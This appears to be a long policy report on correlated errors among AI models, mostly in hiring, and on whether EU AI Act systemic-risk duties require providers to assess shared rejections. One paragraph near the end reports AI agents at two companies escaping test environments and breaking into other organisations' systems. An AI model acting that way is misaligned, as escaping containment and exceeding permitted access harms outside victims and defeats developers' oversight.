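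These numbers need caution, even though they cover seven well-known products. The surgeon picked cases he expected AI systems to get wrong, which makes joint failure more likely. Six of the patients appear twice, once in a multiple-choice question and once in an open one, so there are only 26 separate scenarios. Several of the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions were answers the products had already given elsewhere, which makes agreement on a wrong option more likely. Sharma and colleagues may sell evaluations based on the benchmark, and they did not test doctors on the same cases.

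For hiring, researchers have so far relied on simulations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), about 20% of simulated applicants were rejected by all 20 firms when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had decided independently. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested ten families of language models. Post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training, made the models agree more and was associated with lower callback rates for older applicants. If competing developers use similar methods at this stage, older applicants may not be protected when employers buy models from different companies.

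None of these three studies observed a deployer making decisions about real people. The pymetrics study did, but its models were not language models. No published study appears to have examined the bookkeeper's situation by following the same people through several organisations' products built on current general-purpose models.

### From a model's output to a decision

Even a perfect benchmark would not fully capture what happens to real applicants, who choose where to apply, rewrite their CVs and sometimes try again. Small changes in presentation can also alter the result. When Sharma and colleagues gave the products the same patient in both question formats, 16 of the 42 pairs of verdicts differed. Two employers who give the same model the same CV but different instructions might also get different answers, and a benchmark that uses one set of instructions would then overstate the overlap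 between their decisions.

The share of applicants rejected everywhere also depends on each employer's cut-off. Suppose five employers buy identical scores, and four of them reject the lowest-scoring 40% of applicants while the fifth rejects only the lowest 10%. Only that 10% will be rejected by all five. If the fifth employer adopts the same cut-off as the others, the figure rises to 40% without any change to the model. Some of Pymetrics' clients used its scores to divide applicants into three categories and others into five, but the study counted every score below 0.5 as a rejection.

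Human reviewers can help people whom a system has failed, if they don't make the same mistakes. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products for detecting bleeding in the brain on scans from 3,902 emergency patients at a Stockholm hospital, using each vendor's default settings. Of 176 confirmed bleeds, the products missed 68, 64 and 17. The radiologist who first read each scan missed 24. Together, that radiologist and the best product would have missed 7, compared with about 2 if their errors had been independent. The combined result also assumes that the radiologist would accept every correct alert and dismiss every false one. A reviewer who usually defers to the software would catch fewer of its mistakes, and if reviewers everywhere deferred to the same product, its errors would get past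 all of them.

The study also shows how easily shared failures can go unmeasured. Järlevi and colleagues re-examined a scan only if at least one of the three products or two radiologists had flagged it. They classified the other 3,517 scans as free of bleeding without looking again, so a bleed that all five missed would have counted as five correct answers.

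## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Even if the bookkeeper's five employers bought products built on models from five different companies, her five chances would be less separate the more often those models made the same mistakes. Public leaderboards make this easy to measure, because they test many models on the same questions and publish every answer.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance on questions that both got wrong. They looked only at these questions because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right. The data came from two leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models, mostly ones that anyone can download, to 12,032 harder questions.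 On HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, when random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same developer shared more errors, but having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement on HELM. Accuracy had a larger effect. Agreement rose by about 5 points if one model in a pair was more accurate by one standard deviation, and it rose further if both were accurate. An employer that chooses a different vendor from its rivals but still wants the most accurate model may therefore end up with much the same errors.

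Counting vendors can also overstate how much models' mistakes differ. A Google model called text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

### Do better models err more alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but independent:

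similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1%, so they would agree on 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, they exceed chance by 14 percentage points out of a possible 35, which gives a similarity score of 0.4. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

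Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not an important part of the explanation, though this conclusion was later challenged.

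The overlap also affects testing, since developers and auditors often use one model to mark another's answers. A marker that shares a model's mistake will mark that mistake as correct. All nine models that Goel and colleagues used as markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

### What the overlap does to job applicants

Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models from five companies to score 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. In their simulation, each firm interviewed the top-scoring quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm used the same model, three-quarters of the applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each used a different model, this fell to about 20%. Some of those applicants may have been plainly unsuitable, which the researchers did not check in this version of the simulation.

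A second version gave each firm one job to fill, so the number of people hired was fixed. The results matched Peng and Garg's theory. Applicants who found work were more likely to get an employer they preferred if all the firms shared a model. With a shared model, sending thirty applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely if firms ranked people at random.

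Firms made the worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They made the best hires when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of randomly selected models. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety, so employers acting in their own interest have good reason to choose models that make similar mistakes.

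### How many independent opinions is a group worth?

Statisticians summarise this kind of overlap with an effective number, which is the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as the group:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the size of the group and r is the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Correlated errors cancel less, so averaging divides the variance by a smaller number, the effective number given by the formula. This number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, however large the group.

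*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to AI agents that bet on the answers to two-option questions. When agents ran the same model, their errors correlated at 0.68 on average across four model families. Ten such agents are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters, and a thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.5. In simulated markets using one of the models, ten agents were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. Using forty agents did not help.

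The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten agents with that correlation would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. The models were small, and the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have made the correlation higher than it would be elsewhere.

Other groups of models have produced similarly low numbers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other and found a correlation of 0.39. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had different small models estimate unfamiliar quantities and found that their errors correlated at 0.59.

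| Group | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents running one model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Ten agents, at the correlation between different models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Nine judges from seven model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Thirty estimates from different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.59 | 1.7 |

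### Does changing vendor help?

A lower correlation does not always mean many fewer shared mistakes, because two models can also fail together by chance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two parts. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two screening tools each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of qualified applicants rejected by both is 4% plus 16% times r. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut that share from 9.8% to 8.2%. A more accurate second tool could easily cut it by as much.

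Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They tested 15 downloadable models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to determine from each model's internal activity whether it accepted a claim as true. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of the false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different ones. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would learn far more by testing two models together than by checking who made them.

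Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models that share fewer mistakes without needing an answer key. They collected 38 models' replies to everyday prompts and measured how much better a compression program could shrink two models' replies together than separately. After allowing for length and the mix of characters, pairs whose replies had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. By majority vote, groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. So some models do make different mistakes, but finding them takes measurement, and the gain so far is modest.

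These pairwise figures don't show how many people every system fails. Suppose three tools screen four applicants. In one market, all three tools reject the first applicant, and each tool also rejects a different one of the other three. In another market, every tool accepts the first applicant, and each of the other three is rejected by a different pair of tools. In both markets, each tool rejects two applicants and each pair of tools has exactly one rejection in common, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But only the first market has an applicant whom every tool rejects.

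*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 leading models, reports how often all the models tested got the same question wrong. This happened on 5.2% of the problems in one mathematics test, but on none of the 130 graduate-level science questions that all 52 models in that comparison had answered. Because the rate can differ this much between tests, the number of people rejected everywhere has to be counted directly.

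### Do shared AI errors spread to people?

Human judgement could provide the missing variety, unless people adopt the models' mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that people were doing this on Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three competing companies, first gave probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

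Part of that correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters rightly put the chance of something at 70% and it doesn't happen, both miss by the same amount even though neither made a mistake. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, who also face unexpected outcomes, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions.

To see whether the errors had spread, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes, as forecasts should when news comes in. Once Spiro allowed for this, no clear influence from the models remained.

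The result is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the models it used were newer than the ChatGPT that people could have consulted in early 2023. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than these three models, so its members had little reason to defer to them. A recruiter who has to read two hundred applications under a deadline may be more willing to defer to a model.

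### Similar compared with what?

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a job advertisement, have no answer key, so researchers have to measure the similarity of answers directly. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and scored how close the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from one company produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

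Randomly paired answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs were answers to different prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. In one of the original tests, a higher share of pairs (61%) passed that level, but that test compared each model only with itself.

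Nobody knows how varied people's answers to the same prompts would be. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from people online but did not use them, because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### How the baseline can make the overlap disappear

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the same problem affects multiple-choice tests, where the right answers are known. Any claim that models agree too much depends on a null model, an assumption about how much independent models would agree. Kim's and Goel's groups had adjusted mainly for accuracy. But if some questions are hard for all models, independent models will often get the same ones wrong.

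In an invented example, two screening tools assess 200 qualified applicants, half with ordinary careers and half with unusual ones. Each tool wrongly rejects 10 people from the first group and 50 from the second, and the two tools reject 26 of the same people.

| Null model | Expected number rejected by both | Actual number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 applicants are equally hard to judge (each tool wrong on 30%) | 18 | 26 | 1.44 |
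| Unusual careers are harder to judge (10% and 50%) | 1 + 25 = 26 | 26 | 1.00 |

The tools share more errors than the first null model predicts for independent tools, and exactly as many as the second predicts. If both tools had rejected only 22 of the same people, the overlap would still be higher than the first null model predicts, but lower than the second predicts.

Jo and colleagues made this adjustment with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. They then checked whether pairs of models still agreed more than these estimates predicted. On the same two leaderboards, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted.

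This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the study has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated. As they added other companies' models, some of which could answer the "hard" questions, the overlap among OpenAI's models became visible. The same thing happened with 40 income-prediction models of a single type. Excess agreement is therefore hardest to detect where all the available models are alike.

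Their main theorem goes further and shows that, for any pattern of agreement, some null model can explain all of it while treating the systems as independent. A sufficiently flexible null model can sort cases into any number of types, including a type that every system gets wrong, so that no agreement is left to explain within each type. In the example, an analyst could sort the 200 applicants into four types: 26 whom both tools reject, 34 whom only the first rejects, 34 whom only the second rejects and 106 whom neither rejects. Each tool treats everyone of the same type alike, so the tools would look independent by definition.

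Jo and colleagues advise researchers to include models from varied developers and questions that cover the relevant skills, and to justify both choices. They say the null model should come from a theory of how language models behave rather than from whatever fits the data best. For example, researchers have to decide whether agreement caused by similar training belongs in the null model or is the effect they want to measure. They should then repeat the analysis with every reasonable null model and, if the answer changes, investigate why.

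Jo and colleagues followed this advice and reached different conclusions about the two leaderboards. They concluded that there was some monoculture on Hugging Face's, because its models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families better than any difference in subject knowledge. They could not tell whether there was any on HELM, whose models may be independent or too alike for the overlap to show.

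One way to avoid this circularity is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli used disagreement among 100 people about each pair of sentences as a sign of difficulty. The nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. In the main test, difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 14% with a finer scale. This suggests that much of the overlap in errors is real, at least for that task. However, sentences on which people agree can still be hard for machines, and Kohli's measure would miss this difficulty.

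### What a pass mark would have to fix

Suppose a regulator allowed two screening tools to be sold to competing employers only if their ratio of actual to expected joint failures was below 1.25. The tools in the table would fail under the first null model and pass under the second. They would also pass if the tester included only applicants with ordinary careers, or only those with unusual ones, because the excess appears only when the groups are combined. If the tester estimated difficulty from other models' answers, the result would depend on which models the tester used.

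For the pass mark to mean anything, the regulator would therefore have to fix the null model, the set of models and the set of cases before testing begins. A vendor who could choose them afterwards could nearly always find a combination that passes.

Even a well-chosen ratio measures only how unusual the overlap is. Both tools reject the same 26 qualified people whichever null model is used, and those people are no better off if they were rejected because their applications were hard to judge. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the bookkeeper's five rejections come from a flaw the models share, an employer could help her by switching to a model without it. If careers like hers are hard for any model to assess, switching won't help, and someone will have to look at other evidence, perhaps by phoning her last employer.

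## What do the EU's systemic-risk rules require providers to do?

The EU has set no pass mark of this kind. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to look for "systemic risks", decide whether those risks are acceptable, and explain their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Whether providers have to consider the bookkeeper's five rejections depends on how one reads a single sentence of the Act.

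### Which risks and which models the law covers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties, which depend on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). That definition has three tests. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which in hiring runs from the provider through the vendors to the employers.

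Reach, meaning how many people or businesses use a model, appears only in the impact test. Wide use can therefore make a risk's impact significant, but the risk must still be connected to the model's capabilities.

Under Article 51, a model is in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of some special characteristic. The Commission can change the threshold.

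In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) put the number of models above the threshold at around 25. He argues that computing power is a poor proxy for risk, since a model below the threshold could be dangerous inside critical infrastructure while one above it could be harmless. The same objection applies to hiring, where a vendor that scores millions of CVs may prefer a small, cheap model. If that model's training compute stayed below the threshold, its provider would normally have none of the Article 55 duties.

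### Four duties and a report the provider writes

Providers in the systemic-risk class have four duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level. They must track and report serious incidents. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The duty to assess risks is the one that could help the bookkeeper, because it covers risks that come from a model's use as well as from its development and release.

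Article 55 leaves the details to codes of practice until a European standard is ready. The current Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it meets its duties in another adequate way. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Meta said it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support.

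A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will judge risks. Before releasing a model, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether each risk and the total risk are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back, then repeat the assessment. It sets out its reasoning in a Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

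This is a self-assessment, and the Code does not require the AI Office to approve the result before release. The provider chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its model and reports the outcome. Independent evaluators may take part, and the provider must explain why if none do. The Office can question the report or evaluate the model, but if it does neither, that does not mean it has found the model safe.

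CSET says that signing the code of practice gives a provider a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume it complies with the Act. EU AI Act Article 55 uses that phrase only for European standards, and merely allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. On either account, signing makes it easier for a provider to show that it has met its legal duty, but does not certify what happens to job applicants.

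### How shared rejections could enter the assessment

Suppose most CV-screening tools in the EU run on one model, trained with more compute than the threshold, and the tools keep rejecting the same qualified people. Many of those people have unusual careers, like the bookkeeper. If the provider follows the Code, its staff have several chances to notice the pattern.

Providers begin by listing risks that could be systemic. The Code names five types to start from: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples that providers "will draw upon", including risks to non-discrimination and economic security (Appendix 1.1). Losing access to most jobs in one's occupation plausibly threatens economic security. It is also a matter of discrimination if, say, the model marks applicants down for career breaks and most people who took them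 are mothers.

The staff then consider what kind of risk each one is and where it comes from. The Code's list of characteristics includes "reach-dependent", meaning that the risk increases with the model's reach (Appendix 1.2.2). The possible sources include discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, and the number of business users and end-users (Appendix 1.3). Under the Code, providers should also project current adoption rates forward when they identify risks, so a provider whose model is spreading quickly in recruitment has a reason to consider the risks of wider use there.

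However, user numbers can badly understate a model's effect on hiring, because the end-user of a screening tool is the recruiter, not the applicant. Pymetrics had only 156 employers as clients, but those employers received 4.2 million applications. A provider that counted business users and recruiters could conclude that its model had little reach in hiring, even if the model assessed a large share of job seekers.

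For the analysis stage, Measure 3.1 of the Code requires providers to gather information that isn't tied to their own model, by methods such as market analysis, searches of incident databases, and surveys of how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. A market analysis could reveal how many screening tools run on the model, but the Code's example of one covers the capabilities of competing models, and providers can choose among the methods. Providers must also evaluate the model, and they may use simulations to do so. A provider could therefore run the same CVs through several vendors' products and count the people whom all of them reject, although the Code does not specifically require this.

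After release, providers must monitor the model's capabilities, tendencies or effects (Measure 3.5). They might collect feedback from users, talk regularly to affected groups, or log inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. If a provider sells its own hiring product, it must monitor the model inside that product. The Code has no equivalent requirement for products that other companies build. The provider must document how those products use the model, but only as far as it knows.

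The most promising provisions concern changes after release. In its Model Report, a provider must name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). For example, it could write that its conclusion assumes no more than a third of CV-screening tools run on the model. If that condition fails, or another change in the model's use undermines the conclusion, the provider must update the report and repeat the full assessment (Measure 7.6). If one of the bookkeeper's five employers used the model at release and all five use it two years later, the provider might have to repeat the assessment even though the model has not changed.

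Such a change could also go unnoticed. Providers must update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" have not changed. Affordances are roughly what a model's configuration and setting allow it to do, such as using other software. If the only change is that there are more screening tools, the provider may not have to make a routine update, and someone on its staff would have to notice that the growth had undermined the original conclusion.

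### Where the risk could drop out

The provider could leave shared rejections off its list at the start. The European Commission's chapter treats the Act's three tests, for capability, impact and spread, as essential characteristics of a systemic risk (Appendix 1.2.1), while being reach-dependent is only a contributing one. Shared rejections in hiring could easily pass the tests for impact and spread. The capability test is harder to pass. Pymetrics' narrow game-scoring models also produced shared rejections, so a provider can argue that the harm isn't specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

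Once the provider has taken the risk off its list, it doesn't have to analyse it, set a limit for it or reduce it. The AI Office could still find out, because the Model Report must describe how the provider identified its risks. The public probably couldn't, because providers publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this restriction as a serious limit on outside scrutiny.

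To decide whether a risk that stays on the list is acceptable, providers normally define tiers based on what the model can do (Measure 4.1). This makes sense for cyberattacks, since a model that can break into a bank's computers is more dangerous than one that can't. But it works less well for shared rejections, which become more common as more employers adopt the same model, even though its capabilities stay the same. A tier based only on capabilities would be the same whether one employer used the model or five did.

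The Code would allow a provider to set a limit on the number of qualified people whom most tools reject. Its tiers may take account of risk estimates and other suitable measurements as well as capabilities, and for many risks providers may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. CSET's summary describes the tiers as capability-based and omits the option to use different criteria.

But the provider would set that limit itself. It would also choose the null model, the comparison systems and the applicants to test, and each of these choices can determine the result. The Code requires the provider to describe and justify its criteria in its framework before applying them, which reduces the risk that it will choose criteria to suit the result. The provider can revise the framework later, but it must record what it changed and why.

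The Code requires providers to assess four specified risks for every model and to define tiers for them. The four risks, listed in Appendix 1.4, are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, so the list does not include homogenization.

The Code requires less of a provider that can show its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For example, the provider can skip some updates and need not publish a summary of the Model Report. This saves effort on most dangers, since a second model that is equally unable to help build a weapon probably doesn't need an equally long report. But similarity can be a disadvantage for shared errors, because switching to a similar model does little to avoid them.

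If the provider does everything asked of it and concludes that the shared rejections are unacceptable, it could try to correct the flaw. But the surest way to reduce the overlap in the remaining errors would be for some vendors to switch to a different model. The Code lists restrictive licences among the ways to limit a risk, so the provider could refuse to license its model to more hiring vendors. That would send them to its competitors, though, and a company seems unlikely to volunteer to do that on the basis of its own assessment.

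### Does a provider have to include it?

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter would probably say no. In a statement published with the final text, they said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, because they regarded the capability test as the core of the legal definition. They expected hundreds of models to pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They therefore asked the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold and to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capability.

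There are good reasons for this narrow reading. It gives effect to the words "specific to" and lets a small regulator concentrate on dangers that only the most advanced models create. Other laws still apply to employers who discriminate, whichever model they use. If the duties covered every harm a popular model might cause, providers might write long reports without examining any of those harms closely.

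The broader reading relies on the same definition, which includes reach and fundamental rights. *Recital 110*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes systemic risks as increasing with reach as well as with capabilities. It mentions model fairness and lists harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to "individuals, communities or societies", among its concerns. The Code's examples of risks are open-ended. Its signatories agree to resolve doubts about the lists in good faith and to interpret the Code according to its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A provider that knew most screening tools were rejecting the same qualified people would find it hard to explain why it had left this out of its risk assessment.

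Neither argument settles the matter. The Code's purpose is to reduce systemic risks, so that purpose cannot show that shared rejections are such a risk. When the lists are unclear, the Code refers readers to the likelihood and severity of the harm, and then back to the definition in Article 3(65). A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot remove one of its conditions. On the other side, the drafters' statement is not part of the Code, and their request that the Commission adopt their interpretation suggests that it had not yet clearly done so.

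Shared rejections fail the test if "specific to" covers only harms that less capable models could not cause, but they could pass in some circumstances if it also covers harms that arise through a model's advanced capabilities. For example, only the most capable models might be able to read free-form CVs reliably, and vendors might all choose the same one for that reason. The model's capabilities would then explain why so many employers came to depend on it.

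Elliot Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation gives this some support, because firms hired best with the newest models even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones. How much of that overlap indicates monoculture is disputed. The Act's wording favours the narrow reading for a flaw that any cheap model would share. The broader reading is more persuasive where someone can show that advanced capabilities led to the concentration. For now, a provider could defend either including shared rejections or leaving them out.

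### Is there a blind spot between models and products?

Carey thinks this kind of uncertainty was built into the Act. He argues that lawmakers left "systemic risk" open and so let the companies that create the risk decide much of what it covers. He expects those companies to favour risks they can measure technically. As evidence, he cites the third draft of the Code, which moved fundamental rights to a list of risks that providers might consider. The final Code partly reversed this by making fundamental rights one of the five types of risk that every provider starts from, though not one of the four specified risks.

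His prediction fits homogenization only in part. Researchers can measure it, but a provider can't do so with only its own test results.

Carey also identifies what he calls a blind spot between models and systems. In the Act, a model is the underlying mathematical component, and a system is the product that people use, such as a voice assistant or a CV-screening tool. The systemic-risk duties fall on the model's provider. A company that builds a system on the model has few duties, mainly about transparency, unless the Act lists the system's use as high-risk. A product could therefore count as low-risk in law even though the model's systemic risk reaches people through it.

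An ordinary voice assistant shows this gap more clearly than hiring software does, because it is not normally high-risk under the Act. Even if every assistant on the market failed the same speakers, each product might still meet its few legal duties. The Act does list software that filters job applications as high-risk, so vendors of these tools will have duties of their own. Some deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that duty applies from 2 December 2027.

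The Code applies to models, not systems, but under it providers should consider the software into which others may foreseeably build their model. Article 55 itself covers risks from a model's use. A provider therefore can't dismiss a harm merely because it happens inside another company's product.

Even so, Carey's distinction doesn't fully capture a gap that appears in hiring. The provider, the vendors and the employers could each assess their own part conscientiously without anyone discovering the overlap. Carey considers heavier duties for companies that build on a model, but warns that these could overburden small firms and scatter the work of finding risks among many companies. The bookkeeper's problem already arises because that work is scattered.

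Carey's premise that any system built on a model with systemic risk necessarily carries that risk is also too strong for shared errors. In the experiments with the image model CLIP, the overlap in failures depended on whether developers kept the model unchanged or retrained it. If regulators treated every product built on such a model as equally risky, they would include products that share few errors. They would also miss products built on different models that fail the same people because those models learned from similar data.

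### What the AI Office has asked about so far

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), which went further than any earlier public statement from Brussels.

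The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the Office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. He reports that providers in the systemic-risk class received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission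 wanted to know how providers protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

The question about monitoring use is the closest the Office is known to have come to asking about reach. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen repeated it in a speech in Dublin in October. The public accounts don't indicate whether the Office asked how many businesses use a model, what they use it for or how much of any market depends on it. A provider could answer a general question about monitoring by describing how it detects hackers among its users. None of the accounts mentions homogenization or shared errors,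 but they give only the topics of the questions, not the full text.

Mätzler also reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. A vendor that found a flaw in the model behind its screening tool could use that channel. It would need to know which applicants its rivals had rejected before it could report that their tools were rejecting the same people.

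So far, enforcement has concentrated on security incidents rather than effects that emerge across deployments. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission pressed both companies in November on how many such incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter gave computing power and test results as examples of claims to check, but checking those would not reveal how many employers use a model.

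Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. If the cases go ahead, they may settle how far the duties apply inside a provider's laboratory, but probably not whether a provider must look for harm that arises because many employers have chosen the same model.

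## Should wide use alone bring a model under the EU's systemic-risk rules?

A small model can screen millions of job applicants and still fall below the training-compute threshold for the systemic-risk duties. But the Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and the grounds it can consider include how widely people use the model.

### The route through reach

Under recital 111 of the EU AI Act, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Both sides of the dispute can quote this sentence, because it also starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Lawmakers also mentioned reach in recital 110.

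Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria for designation. The Commission must consider whether a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. It must presume a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion, with no set threshold. The other criteria mostly concern the model itself, such as its training data, benchmark results and the tools it can use.

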